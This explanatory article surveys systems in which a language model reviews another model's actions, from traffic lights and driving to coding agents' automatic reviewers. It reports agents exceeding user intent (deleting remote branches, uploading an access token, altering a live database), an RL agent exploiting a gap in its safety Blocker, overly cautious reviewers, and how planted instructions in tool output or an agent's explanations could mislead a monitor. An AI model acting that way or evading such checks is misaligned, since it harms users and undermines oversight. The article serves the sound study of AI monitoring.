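# Language models as reviewers of another model's actions

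## How one model reviews another model's actions

A propose-then-review system divides a decision between two models. The proposer picks an action, such as the next phase of a traffic light, the next stretch of a robot arm's movement or the next command in a programmer's terminal. The reviewer judges that action before or while it takes effect, and can stop or change it. In recent systems the reviewer is usually a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text) or a vision-language model, which also takes images. The proposer may also be a language model, or a much smaller network that doesn't process text at all. Engineers use the term "policy" for a trained model that maps what it observes to an action.

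Using a reviewer is appealing partly because it can be added to a policy without changing the policy itself. Training leaves gaps in every policy, and retraining costs money and may open new ones. Whether the pair is more reliable than the policy alone depends on how often the reviewer wrongly approves or wrongly rejects actions, and on what the system does after each review.

### One decision at a traffic light

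Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *iLLM-TSC*, built a system of this kind for a simulated four-way intersection. Every five seconds, a policy chooses which of four phases gets the green light. The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, in this case the average time vehicles wait. For each of eight traffic movements, the policy receives five numbers that give the speed, road occupancy, queue length in metres, queue length in vehicles, and whether the movement currently has a green light, but not whether an ambulance is present.

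In one test case, an emergency vehicle approaches and the traffic-signal policy proposes Phase 0, which serves the lanes with more waiting cars. A program describes the situation in text for GPT-4, the reviewer, listing the proposed phase, the occupancy and queue of each movement, the movements with an emergency vehicle, and a few rules, including that emergency vehicles have priority. GPT-4 answers in a fixed format with a judgement, an explanation and a phase number, but only the number reaches the signal. In this case GPT-4 chose Phase 2, and the emergency vehicle got through. In ordinary traffic it endorsed the policy's choice. If the program can't find a phase number in the answer, it asks again, and after three failed attempts it runs the original proposal.

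The policy π turns an observation *o* into a proposed action *a* = π(*o*). The reviewer *R* takes that action and its own input *x* and returns a verdict *v* = *R*(*x*, *a*). The system then carries out *a*′, which depends on *v* and may be the proposed action, another action, or nothing. If *v* is missing or unreadable, a fallback rule determines *a*′.

The input *x* can contain more or less information than *o*. In the intersection example, it contained more, because the policy had no data on emergency vehicles. In Claude Code, a coding agent, it contains less. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineers removed the agent's explanations so that it could not persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and removed the output of its tools because an attacker might plant instructions there.

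A language model can be misled by what it reads, so withholding information from a reviewer can improve its judgments. When Anthropic's engineers put the agent's messages and the tool output back into their reviewer's input, it did worse on a test set of commands that overstepped the user's wishes. This is compatible with Ray's (2026) proof, in *What Can Be Enforced?*, that richer input never worsens the best attainable trade-off between letting bad actions through and blocking good ones. The proof concerns the best possible rule for a given input, which can ignore whatever does not help it.

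### Four kinds of verdict

The simplest verdict is a veto. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a monitor holds back an agent's tool call (such as a request to run a command or edit a file), works out the state the call would produce, and discards the call if a rule forbids that state. The agent receives the reason and can try something else. How much a veto sets back the agent's work depends largely on that second try. OpenAI found that, in its internal use of the coding agent Codex, the agent went on to find an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

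With a replacement verdict, the reviewer supplies the action, as when GPT-4 changed Phase 0 to Phase 2. This gives the reviewer more power than a veto does, but it can correctly reject a proposal and still replace it with something worse. Ray shows that, for rules a program can check exactly, being able to replace actions doesn't let a reviewer enforce any more safety rules than blocking does. Its only benefit there is saving useful work that blocking would lose.

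In candidate selection, the reviewer chooses among several proposed actions. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot policy that first writes a short plan and then generates movements. The policy might correctly plan to grasp the soup can but then generate movements that grasp the cream cheese. The system samples several movement sequences from the policy, simulates each, and has an off-the-shelf vision-language model pick the one whose outcome fits the plan. In the general form, used in *DiVeR* (2026), the policy produces candidates *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the reviewer scores each, and the robot executes the candidate with the highest *R*(*x*, *a*ᵢ). This formula has no option to refuse, so if all the candidates are bad, the robot still executes the one with the highest score.

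The last kind of verdict stops a run in progress. A robot monitor may halt an arm when camera images indicate that a grasp has failed or is about to fail. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) covers several such monitors and notes that large models may be too slow for high-frequency control and that overly cautious monitors cause frequent false stops. Coding agents use a cruder method that counts denials. Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in total, and OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex, has a similar cutoff that aborts the agent's current turn.

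### Misses and false blocks

A reviewer that can only allow or block makes two kinds of error, and each has its own rate:

miss rate = bad actions allowed ÷ all bad actions

false-block rate = acceptable actions blocked ÷ all acceptable actions

"Bad" here means that the action should have been stopped. Other names for the two are false-negative rate and false-positive rate. Take an invented reviewer and 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are bad, a base rate of 2%:

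| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Acceptable actions | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is 4/20, or 20%, and the false-block rate is 49/980, or 5%. Without the reviewer, all 20 bad actions would have gone through, and with it only 4 do. But 49 of the 65 blocks, about three in four, stopped an acceptable action, because bad actions are so rare that 5% of the acceptable actions is more than 80% of the bad ones.

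Many reviewers produce a score, and the system blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. A miss rate alone is very little use for judging a reviewer, because a useless reviewer that blocks every action would have a miss rate of zero. When the reviewer replaces an action or selects one from several, even the miss and false-block rates together are not enough, because the result also depends on the quality of the action the reviewer proposes. Researchers then measure the outcome of the whole task, such as waiting time or the share of tasks the robot completes.

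Blocking an action also changes what the agent proposes next, so the reviewer soon faces actions that would never have come up otherwise. Ray proves that the combined system's behavior cannot always be predicted from error rates measured in runs without blocking. To find out how it behaves, one has to run the agent and reviewer together or have an accurate model of how the agent reacts to blocks.

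### Failing open and failing closed

A reviewer can time out, lose its connection or return text that the system can't parse. The system fails open if it then carries out the proposed action anyway, and fails closed if it blocks the action. The traffic system fails open after the reviewer's third unreadable answer.

Whether the system fails open or closed affects both error rates. Suppose the invented reviewer gives no usable answer for 2% of actions, good and bad alike. If the system fails open, it allows all of those actions, so the miss rate rises from 20% to 21.6% and the false-block rate falls from 5% to 4.9%. If it fails closed, it blocks them all, so the miss rate falls to 19.6% and the false-block rate rises to 6.9%. These figures don't hold if an attacker can crash the reviewer on purpose, because a system that fails open treats a crash as an approval.

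Failing closed, which means blocking an action when its review fails, is often the careful option for software. In Ray's model, a blocked action has no outside effect, so blocking can never itself break a safety rule. The model leaves out delay, retries and other side effects. A traffic light has no such neutral option, because holding the present phase is also a decision and may keep an ambulance waiting at a red light. The designers of such a system have to choose beforehand which action counts as "closed". It also helps to distinguish a reviewer's timeout from a denial. Codex reports the two separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

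### Related techniques, and the order reversed

Much work that combines language models with reinforcement learning is about training. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists "reward designer" among the roles a language model can play. In this role it helps produce the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to earn more of it. A reviewer does not change the weights. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes systems where a language model helps train a policy from systems where neither model trains the other. If someone removes the second model, a policy trained with its help keeps what it learned from the reward, at least for a while, whereas a policy that was only reviewed goes back to proposing and executing actions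 as before.

*RoVer* (2025) uses a reward model while the robot is working to score variations on the action of a policy whose weights stay frozen. The reviewer can also learn from the outcomes of the policy's earlier runs, as in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where the policy is also frozen.

Self-criticism, in which a model rereads and revises its own answer, differs from review because the model that made the mistake also decides whether to change anything. A second copy of that model would still count as a reviewer if it had its own input and a program enforced its verdict.

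Another model can also review the language model's suggestions. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave a kitchen robot a set of learned skills such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, a language model in their system, SayCan, estimates the probability that the skill is a useful next step for the user's request. A value function, trained by reinforcement learning, estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. The system multiplies the two estimates and executes the skill with the highest product, so a skill that the value function rates near zero has little chance of being chosen, even if the language model rates it highly.

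Human raters judged plans for 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. They accepted 84% of the plans when value functions helped choose the actions, and 67% when the language model chose alone. The gain was largest on eleven instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and its surroundings, where acceptance rose from 18% to 64%. A language model asked about a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner in a room that has none. The value functions added an estimate of what the robot could do at that moment. At the intersection the roles were reversed, and the language model supplied information that the small policy lacked.

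### From a human overseer to a trained blocker

Gatekeepers are older than language models. Computer security has had the reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a resource, since the 1970s. Control engineers have the shield, which removes actions that a formal model shows to be unsafe. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is an early study of a learned gatekeeper, intended to let an agent learn by trial and error without ever committing certain errors, even at the start.

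Their scheme puts a human between the agent and its environment. The human looks at the current state and the proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe one and gives the agent a penalty. The system records every decision. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained an image-recognition network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions, and it permanently replaced the human. The Blocker worked from larger, colour images, while the agents received small greyscale ones. To keep misses rare, the researchers set the Blocker's threshold very low at first and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

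The experiments used three Atari games and defined one type of event in each as a catastrophe. A player could avert each catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game. Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | "Up" | None |
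| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | The same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent had to choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

In Pong, the Blocker also stopped agents it had not been trained on from entering the forbidden zone, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering it.

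To test whether penalties alone were enough, a comparison group of agents received large negative rewards for catastrophes, but nobody blocked their actions. They had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate never settled at zero. In Pong, the cause seems to have been forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted the forbidden move in about one episode in a hundred, and the rate went down only when the researchers switched learning off. An agent that keeps learning therefore still needs the reviewer.

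In Road Runner, dying at the right moment on Level 1 lets a player repeat part of the level and collect more points than Level 2 would yield, so the reward encouraged the deaths that the Blocker was meant to prevent. An early Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike others in the game, which is presumably why the Blocker misjudged it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had no concept of a Blocker, but it found the gap through ordinary exploration because it was rewarded whenever the Blocker missed. Error rates measured on unblocked runs can fail to reveal this feedback. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the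 average death rate twentyfold, though not to zero.

The other limit was human time. Saunders and colleagues calculate the labelling time by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. It was that short because an untrained agent makes mistakes constantly. A better proposer makes fewer mistakes, so teaching a reviewer from them takes longer. If the agent already avoided most catastrophes and only one observation in 100,000 were useful, the same simple lesson would take 110 days of labelling.

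Later work has tried to automate more of the human's role. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to interrupt a robot in training, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a human can still take over as a last resort. Using a language model reduces the human's work in a different way, because it can be instructed in words. Pang and colleagues stated the priority of emergency vehicles in a single line of the prompt, whereas the overseers of Pong needed 120 labelled catastrophes to teach that one strip of the screen was forbidden.

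## The case for a language model that checks a trained controller

Reinforcement learning makes a controller good at whatever its reward measures. A traffic policy rewarded for keeping average waits short learns to clear queues, but it doesn't learn to prioritize ambulances, because the reward treats them like any other vehicle. Engineers can add ambulances to the reward, but they then have to decide how much more heavily to weight an ambulance's wait, and train and test the policy again. They have to repeat this process for anything else they left out, such as a flooded lane or a police officer directing traffic.

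The main argument for using a language model as the reviewer is that much of what rewards leave out is common knowledge. People have often written that ambulances go first and that a green light is wasted on a blocked road. A model trained on such text can apply this knowledge to situations the controller never met in training, and an engineer can change the model's priorities by editing a sentence. The controller still does what it is good at, weighing queues against each other every few seconds. Pang and colleagues argue for their traffic system, iLLM-TSC, on the grounds that controllers trained by reinforcement learning often fail in unfamiliar conditions and that language models have not learned the traffic patterns of a particular junction. If they are right, the pair should do better than either model alone, especially in unusual situations. The argument also assumes that a language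 model can tell a bad choice from a good one that merely looks odd, which is disputed.

### Waiting times at one intersection

In iLLM-TSC, GPT-4 can replace the phase the traffic policy picks, as it did for the ambulance. Pang and colleagues compared the system with five others in a traffic simulator. One switches phases every 25 seconds regardless of traffic, and another, SOTL, follows simple rules. The other three are trained controllers: ADLight; SARL-TSC, which uses recent history to cope with faulty observations; and EMVLight, whose training takes emergency vehicles into account. In a second set of runs, the researchers degraded the communication between sensors and controller, so that each reading had a 20% chance of getting lost and the readings that arrived contained random noise. The table gives average waits in seconds.

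| Controller | Ordinary vehicles, normal | Emergency vehicles, normal | Ordinary vehicles, degraded | Emergency vehicles, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 22.6 | 40.5 | – | – |
| SOTL | 19.8 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 23.8 |
| ADLight | 18.6 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| EMVLight | 17.4 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 13.0 |
| SARL-TSC | 14.3 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| iLLM-TSC | 16.4 | 11.5 | 17.0 | 9.5 |

Degraded communication does not affect fixed timing, which uses no sensor data. Pang and colleagues emphasise that iLLM-TSC reduced waits for ordinary vehicles relative to ADLight, by 11.9% in normal traffic and 17.5% with degraded communication. In normal traffic, SARL-TSC did better than iLLM-TSC for ordinary vehicles and EMVLight did better for emergency vehicles. iLLM-TSC came second for both, and neither of the other two placed that high on both, so it was a good compromise. With degraded communication,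 it came first for both.

In one of the degraded cases, a queue reading arrived as −1, a sign that the data was missing. The policy chose a phase for two movements whose lanes were only 6.9% and 17.5% full. GPT-4 identified the reading as an error and instead gave the green light to 21 vehicles waiting elsewhere. The argument relies on this sort of common sense, although a line of code that treats −1 as missing would also have caught the error.

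The experiment is too small to settle much. It covers one simulated intersection, and Pang and colleagues don't report the number of runs or the spread of the results. In the reported results, emergency vehicles waited two seconds less under iLLM-TSC when the data got worse, even though their total travel time rose from 80.5 to 92 seconds, so differences of a second or two may be chance. The comparison also leaves out iLLM-TSC's policy running without GPT-4. ADLight uses the same training algorithm but is a different controller, so part of the 11.9% and the 17.5% may come from differences between the two policies.

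### More information or better judgement?

GPT-4 had information about the ambulance and its priority that the policy lacked, so part of the benefit may come from that information, which other kinds of controller could also use. EMVLight was trained with it and kept emergency waits slightly shorter in normal traffic. *SIGMA* (2026) also builds emergency priority into the trained controller. Its language model translates an operator's instructions into priorities, and the controller can still run without that signal. A simple rule that gives a green light to any approach with an emergency vehicle would use the same information, but Pang and colleagues did not test one.

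Without the hints in its prompt, including the line about priority, GPT-4 still acknowledged the emergency vehicle in its answer but favoured the busiest movements. It presumably had the relevant knowledge from its training but did not act on that knowledge until the prompt stated the rule. This was one scene with a model that is now old, so the result is only a warning. Across the wider test, asking GPT-4 to reason in set steps cut waits for ordinary vehicles by about 15%, and adding the hints cut them by about 5% more.

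In *ReasonLight*, the same group (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled two real intersections, a busy crossroads in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, and a suburban T-junction in Massy, France. A vision-language model describes the junction's camera views. A language model reads this description together with the sensor data and the phase proposed by the trained policy, then keeps or replaces that phase. This experiment is better than the group's earlier work because it also ran the same trained policy with the reviewer switched off, a comparison the earlier work lacked.

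With the reviewer on, the average wait for emergency vehicles fell from 13.2 to 1.5 seconds in Hong Kong and from 12.3 to 2.5 seconds in France. The average wait for ordinary vehicles rose from 11.5 to 12.7 seconds in Hong Kong and from 10.8 to 12.9 seconds in France. When a vision-language model controlled the Hong Kong lights without the policy, ordinary vehicles waited 17.6 seconds and emergency vehicles 5.9 seconds, both longer than with the policy and the reviewer together. This supports the claim that the two models complement each other.

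The pair's advantage also depends on the policy it is compared with. Under UniTSA, another trained controller, which its designers optimised for general traffic efficiency, emergency vehicles in Hong Kong waited 5.2 seconds and ordinary vehicles only 10.3 seconds, without any reviewer. UniTSA's improvement in emergency waits was about two thirds as large as the reviewer's in Hong Kong and about a quarter as large in France.

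The researchers then used the Hong Kong intersection to test versions of the reviewer with different parts of its instructions. Every version received the camera descriptions, the sensor data and the basic signal rules.

| System | Ordinary wait (s) | Emergency wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| Reviewer with only an answer format | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| With written guidelines as well | 16.1 | 4.7 |
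| With guidelines and set reasoning steps | 12.7 | 1.5 |

When the prompt specified only an answer format, the reviewer increased ordinary waits by almost three quarters and shortened emergency waits by only two seconds. So the extra information and the model's general knowledge were not enough. The reviewer became useful once people had written down which priorities matter and how to weigh them. These guidelines included serving emergency vehicles and avoiding blocked movements, the two events in the tests. Pang and colleagues call the adaptation "zero-shot", and neither the policy nor the language model trained on these events, but the people who wrote the prompt had thought of both.

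Even so, writing a guideline takes far less work than retraining a controller, and it can bring large gains. In a further test, the researchers blocked one approach for 50 seconds. The policy's data showed a growing queue but no barrier, so it could keep giving green time to cars that couldn't move. With the reviewer, average waits fell for both groups this time, from 20.5 to 16.7 seconds for ordinary vehicles and from 29.6 to 6.1 seconds for emergency vehicles. A proper test of general knowledge would use an event that neither the policy's training nor the reviewer's prompt had covered.

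### Calling the model only when the choice is unclear

ReasonLight needs about four seconds per decision and consults its language model every time. In Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, the model has less to do. A small neural network forecasts traffic for the next minute, and the controller scores each phase by the demand it would serve and proposes the one with the highest score. The system consults the language model only if queues or waits have recently grown past a threshold, or if the two best phases have nearly equal scores:

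*D*(*a*₁) − *D*(*a*₂) < *τ*

Here *D* is the forecast demand for a phase, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two best phases, and *τ* is a threshold the engineer sets. The language model can accept the proposal, reject it or change the length of the green light. If the model's answer does not fit the required format, the system returns to the original proposal. Fixed rules check the result before it reaches the signal.

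Calling the language model selectively saves time and money, but it partly conflicts with the reason for having a reviewer. The reviewer is supposed to catch what the controller cannot detect, yet the controller's own measurements are used to determine when to consult it. An ambulance on a quiet road doesn't lengthen a queue and may not bring two scores close together, so it might never trigger a call to the language model. Shi's design handles emergency vehicles with fixed rules instead. It is unknown whether the design works. The paper includes tables of improvements over the same controller without the language model, but Shi labels them "illustrative simulated results" and notes that actual simulation output should replace them.

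### Driving

A driving system can consult a language model when fixed rules reject the policy's proposals, rather than when the policy is uncertain. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), an existing driving policy proposes trajectories, the paths a car would follow over the next few seconds, and fixed rules score them for collisions, lane keeping and progress. A vision-language model, Claude Opus 5 in the main experiments, helps correct the list of objects that the rules rely on. When the rules reject every proposed trajectory, it also chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, going around an obstacle or reversing. The rules check that manoeuvre too, so the language model does not make the final decision.

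The researchers tested the system on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes that pairs familiar situations with unusual ones. They added the parts one at a time to a policy called SparseDriveV2 and left the policy itself unchanged.

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With fixed rules, braking when they reject everything | 60.0% | 0.095 |
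| With corrected scene information as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rules prevented most collisions but left the car stuck more often, so slightly fewer routes succeeded. Better information about the scene then raised success by 14 points. The language model does not account for all of that gain, because SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the full system also has lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and extra detectors that the researchers trained to find pedestrians and obstacles. When they gave the system the simulator's exact data about its surroundings, success rose to 90.3%. BridgeDrive, a stronger policy that already uses lidar, gained less, rising from 85.0% to 90.3%, but it had less room to improve. Nearly all of its gain came on the unusual routes, as we would expect from the argument for a reviewer.

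The last step shows the language model's judgement more clearly. When the system picked at random among the available manoeuvres, 73.0% of routes succeeded, slightly fewer than with braking and waiting. When the language model picked, 77.0% succeeded. Letting it also adjust the manoeuvre and try up to three times raised success to 77.3%, and success reached 83.4% only when it also received the rules' reasons for rejecting its earlier choices. All these versions used the same scene information, so the gains over random choice reflect better selection, helped by feedback from the rules. However, collisions rose from one in twenty routes with braking to about one in seven, which is still a third of the policy's rate without any supervision.

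The choice of language model mattered less. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, reached 80.5%, and GPT-6 Astra matched Opus 5 at 83.4% with slightly fewer collisions.

Adding a language model does not always improve performance. The researchers compared AutoAgent0 with an adapted version of AESOP, an earlier method in which an alarm prompts a language model to choose between carrying on and heading for a safe place to stop. On a subset of the routes, the success rate fell from 63.8% with the policy alone to 48.8% with AESOP, perhaps because frequent interventions kept the car from making progress. Giving AESOP AutoAgent0's manoeuvres raised its success rate to 61.3%, still below the policy alone, while AutoAgent0 reached 83.8% on the same routes.

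### Putting the knowledge into the policy instead

Recent work on power grids and network defence uses the language model earlier, while the policy is still learning. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026), the policy learns from a store of its past actions, and a language model periodically looks for costly or risky ones and proposes replacements. *Ask the Expert* (2026) uses the training reward to pass a language model's advice to a network defender. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) also uses a language model to guide a network defender's training, making it more efficient. If the policy absorbs this advice, it can act quickly without a reviewer, but it will be no better prepared for events that nobody thought of during training.

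A policy can also learn a language model's faults. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025) tested language models of up to 14 billion parameters that scored a highway-driving policy's actions during training. The approaches that used a language model were systematically too cautious despite instructions to be efficient, and the degree of caution depended on the model.

In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) had a language model overrule policies during training. The policies steer three simulated aircraft fighting a wildfire, and at intervals the language model gives the aircraft destinations that temporarily override that steering. In one version, it followed a fixed instruction to send each aircraft to its closest fire. In the other, a language model first devised a strategy. Without intervention, the aircraft earned an average reward of 1.2 for putting out burning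 trees. The fixed instruction raised this to 13.8 or 15.8, depending on the language model, and the invented strategies raised it to only 5.9 or 6.7. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says the strategies had the stronger effect. Both language models were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. As at the Hong Kong intersection, the language model was most useful when a person had already set the priorities.

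### An insulin adviser

*Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, by Lops, Ramdan and colleagues (July 2026), presents a controller for people with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, a policy chooses how fast an insulin pump should run, and a small language model recommends a dose. If the policy's possible actions are narrowly spread and the two recommendations nearly agree, the system uses the policy's rate. If the actions are widely spread, it gives the policy's recommendation a weight of 40% and the language model's 60%. In other cases, it averages the two. The system then applies the same fixed limits as when the policy runs alone.

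The researchers tested it on ten virtual adults, with twenty simulated days each. On average, time with blood sugar in the healthy range rose from 71.8% with the policy alone to 86.0% with the adviser, and time with dangerously low blood sugar fell from 5.3% to 2.4%. The system also delivered more insulin, about 57 units a day instead of 50, and Lops and colleagues note that this may explain part of the gain. Some virtual adults did worse with the adviser: one's time in the healthy range fell from 94.4% to 77.0%, and another's time with low blood sugar rose from 0.3% to 11.3%.

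It would be easy to read this as a success for a language model's medical knowledge, but the adviser learned its doses from invented records. The researchers calculated each recommended dose with a simple formula and added random noise:

dose = 0.05 × (glucose − 100)

A reading of 145 mg/dL, for example, gives about 2.3 units. The records also listed the time of day and the size of the meal, but the formula uses neither, so the adviser learned, at best, a straight line that a program could compute directly. The results from Lops and colleagues suggest that a second opinion can help a policy with only sixteen simulated days of training. They did not test the formula without the language model, so the results show little about what a language model adds.

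### Judgement with the mistakes already found

In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) came closer to isolating the language model's judgement. They trained a policy for a simulated cleaning robot that has to avoid collisions and keep its battery charged. They then used a model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability that a system will reach a given state, to find every situation where the policy's next action could lead directly to a failure. Given a description of the robot's world, the situation and the bad action, GPT-4 Turbo suggested a different action. The researchers put these replacements into the policy and ran the model checker again.

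Because the model checker had already found the mistakes, GPT-4 Turbo could not miss any or raise false alarms. It only had to choose a better action. For comparison, the researchers used the policy's own second choice in the same situations. The table gives the probability of each failure.

| Failure | Original policy | GPT-4 Turbo's choice | Policy's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.660 |
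| Charging at the wrong time | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For three of the four failures, the language model did exactly as well as the controller's second choice, which takes almost no computation to look up. It did clearly better at preventing the robot from running out of energy, where the second choice made things worse. This is real evidence of useful judgement, but it comes from one small simulated world. The setup was also generous, since few working systems have a complete model of their surroundings that could find the mistakes in advance.

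The result also depended on how the researchers described that world. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo the simulation's formal code instead of a plain-English explanation, its suggestions more than doubled the probability of idling wrongly, from 0.023 to 0.050. The probability of running out of energy was 0.406 with the general description and 0.265 with one written for the energy problem.

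## The case for an automatic reviewer in place of human approval

In a coding agent, a language-model reviewer usually replaces a person, whereas at a road junction or in a self-driving car it checks decisions that nobody was checking before. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on its user's computer, and products such as Claude Code used to ask the user to approve most steps that could do damage. The argument for using a second model instead is that people who have to approve hundreds of steps stop reading them. The prompts then slow the work down without protecting much, and a model that reads the two-hundredth command as closely as the first would be a safer check.

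On this view, the reviewer only has to do better than users do on an ordinary working day, even if a careful engineer would do better still. Companies have already acted on the argument. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor now start with an automatic reviewer by default. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe a similar default for new users of Cursor, another coding tool.

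### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after seeing enough prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and 3% of individual permission requests. Users do push back on some things, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they think it is dangerous.

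Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any command that starts Python or a similar interpreter. A Python script can do almost anything, so such a rule comes close to allowing everything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit in a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users. Without an automatic reviewer, then, many people would have no review.

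Research from outside the companies also supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports of trouble it studied. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files; for example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

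In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a gap small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), and differences in how much they used agents didn't explain this. The figures are self-reported, and a quick glance is reasonable for some actions. Respondents were most careful with passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often let the agent read them without close review.

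In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A program that offers to "always allow" a command after several approvals could therefore create a permanent rule from approvals the user gave without paying attention.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's reviewer is part of auto mode, a setting the company introduced in March 2026. The reviewer is meant mainly to catch agents that are too eager to help. The company's incident log includes an agent that deleted remote copies of code branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Each was working on its task but went further than the user intended. The engineers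 tuned auto mode to catch such overreach and honest mistakes, though it also applies to agents that follow an attacker's instructions or pursue their own goals.

When the agent proposes an action, auto mode goes through the following steps:

1. Actions that only read or search run immediately, and so does anything the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode ignores the user's broadest rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
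2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, a separate call to a language model. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it doesn't block the action, the action runs.
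4. If the first stage flags the action, the model receives the same input again and reasons about it before answering. Only a block at this second stage stops the action.
5. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. At the limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in total, the user takes over, or the program ends if no user is present.

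The quick first stage keeps costs down, since most actions pass it and never need the slower reasoning.

The reviewer's instructions include more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending it outside the company or switching off logging. The reviewer must also judge whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server, the reviewer should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the request was "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, the reviewer should block the cancellation too, since the job may belong to a colleague.

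An agent can also pass part of its work to a second agent. The second agent would receive the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so everything it did would look authorized. Auto mode therefore reviews the instructions when the first agent hands them over, and reviews the second agent's actions again when the results come back.

### What the reviewer reads

Auto mode shows its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's commands, because the agent's explanations and the results of its tools could mislead it. The engineers argue that the reviewer rarely needs the tool results anyway. For example, sending passwords to an unknown web address goes against the user's wishes no matter which file the suggestion came from.

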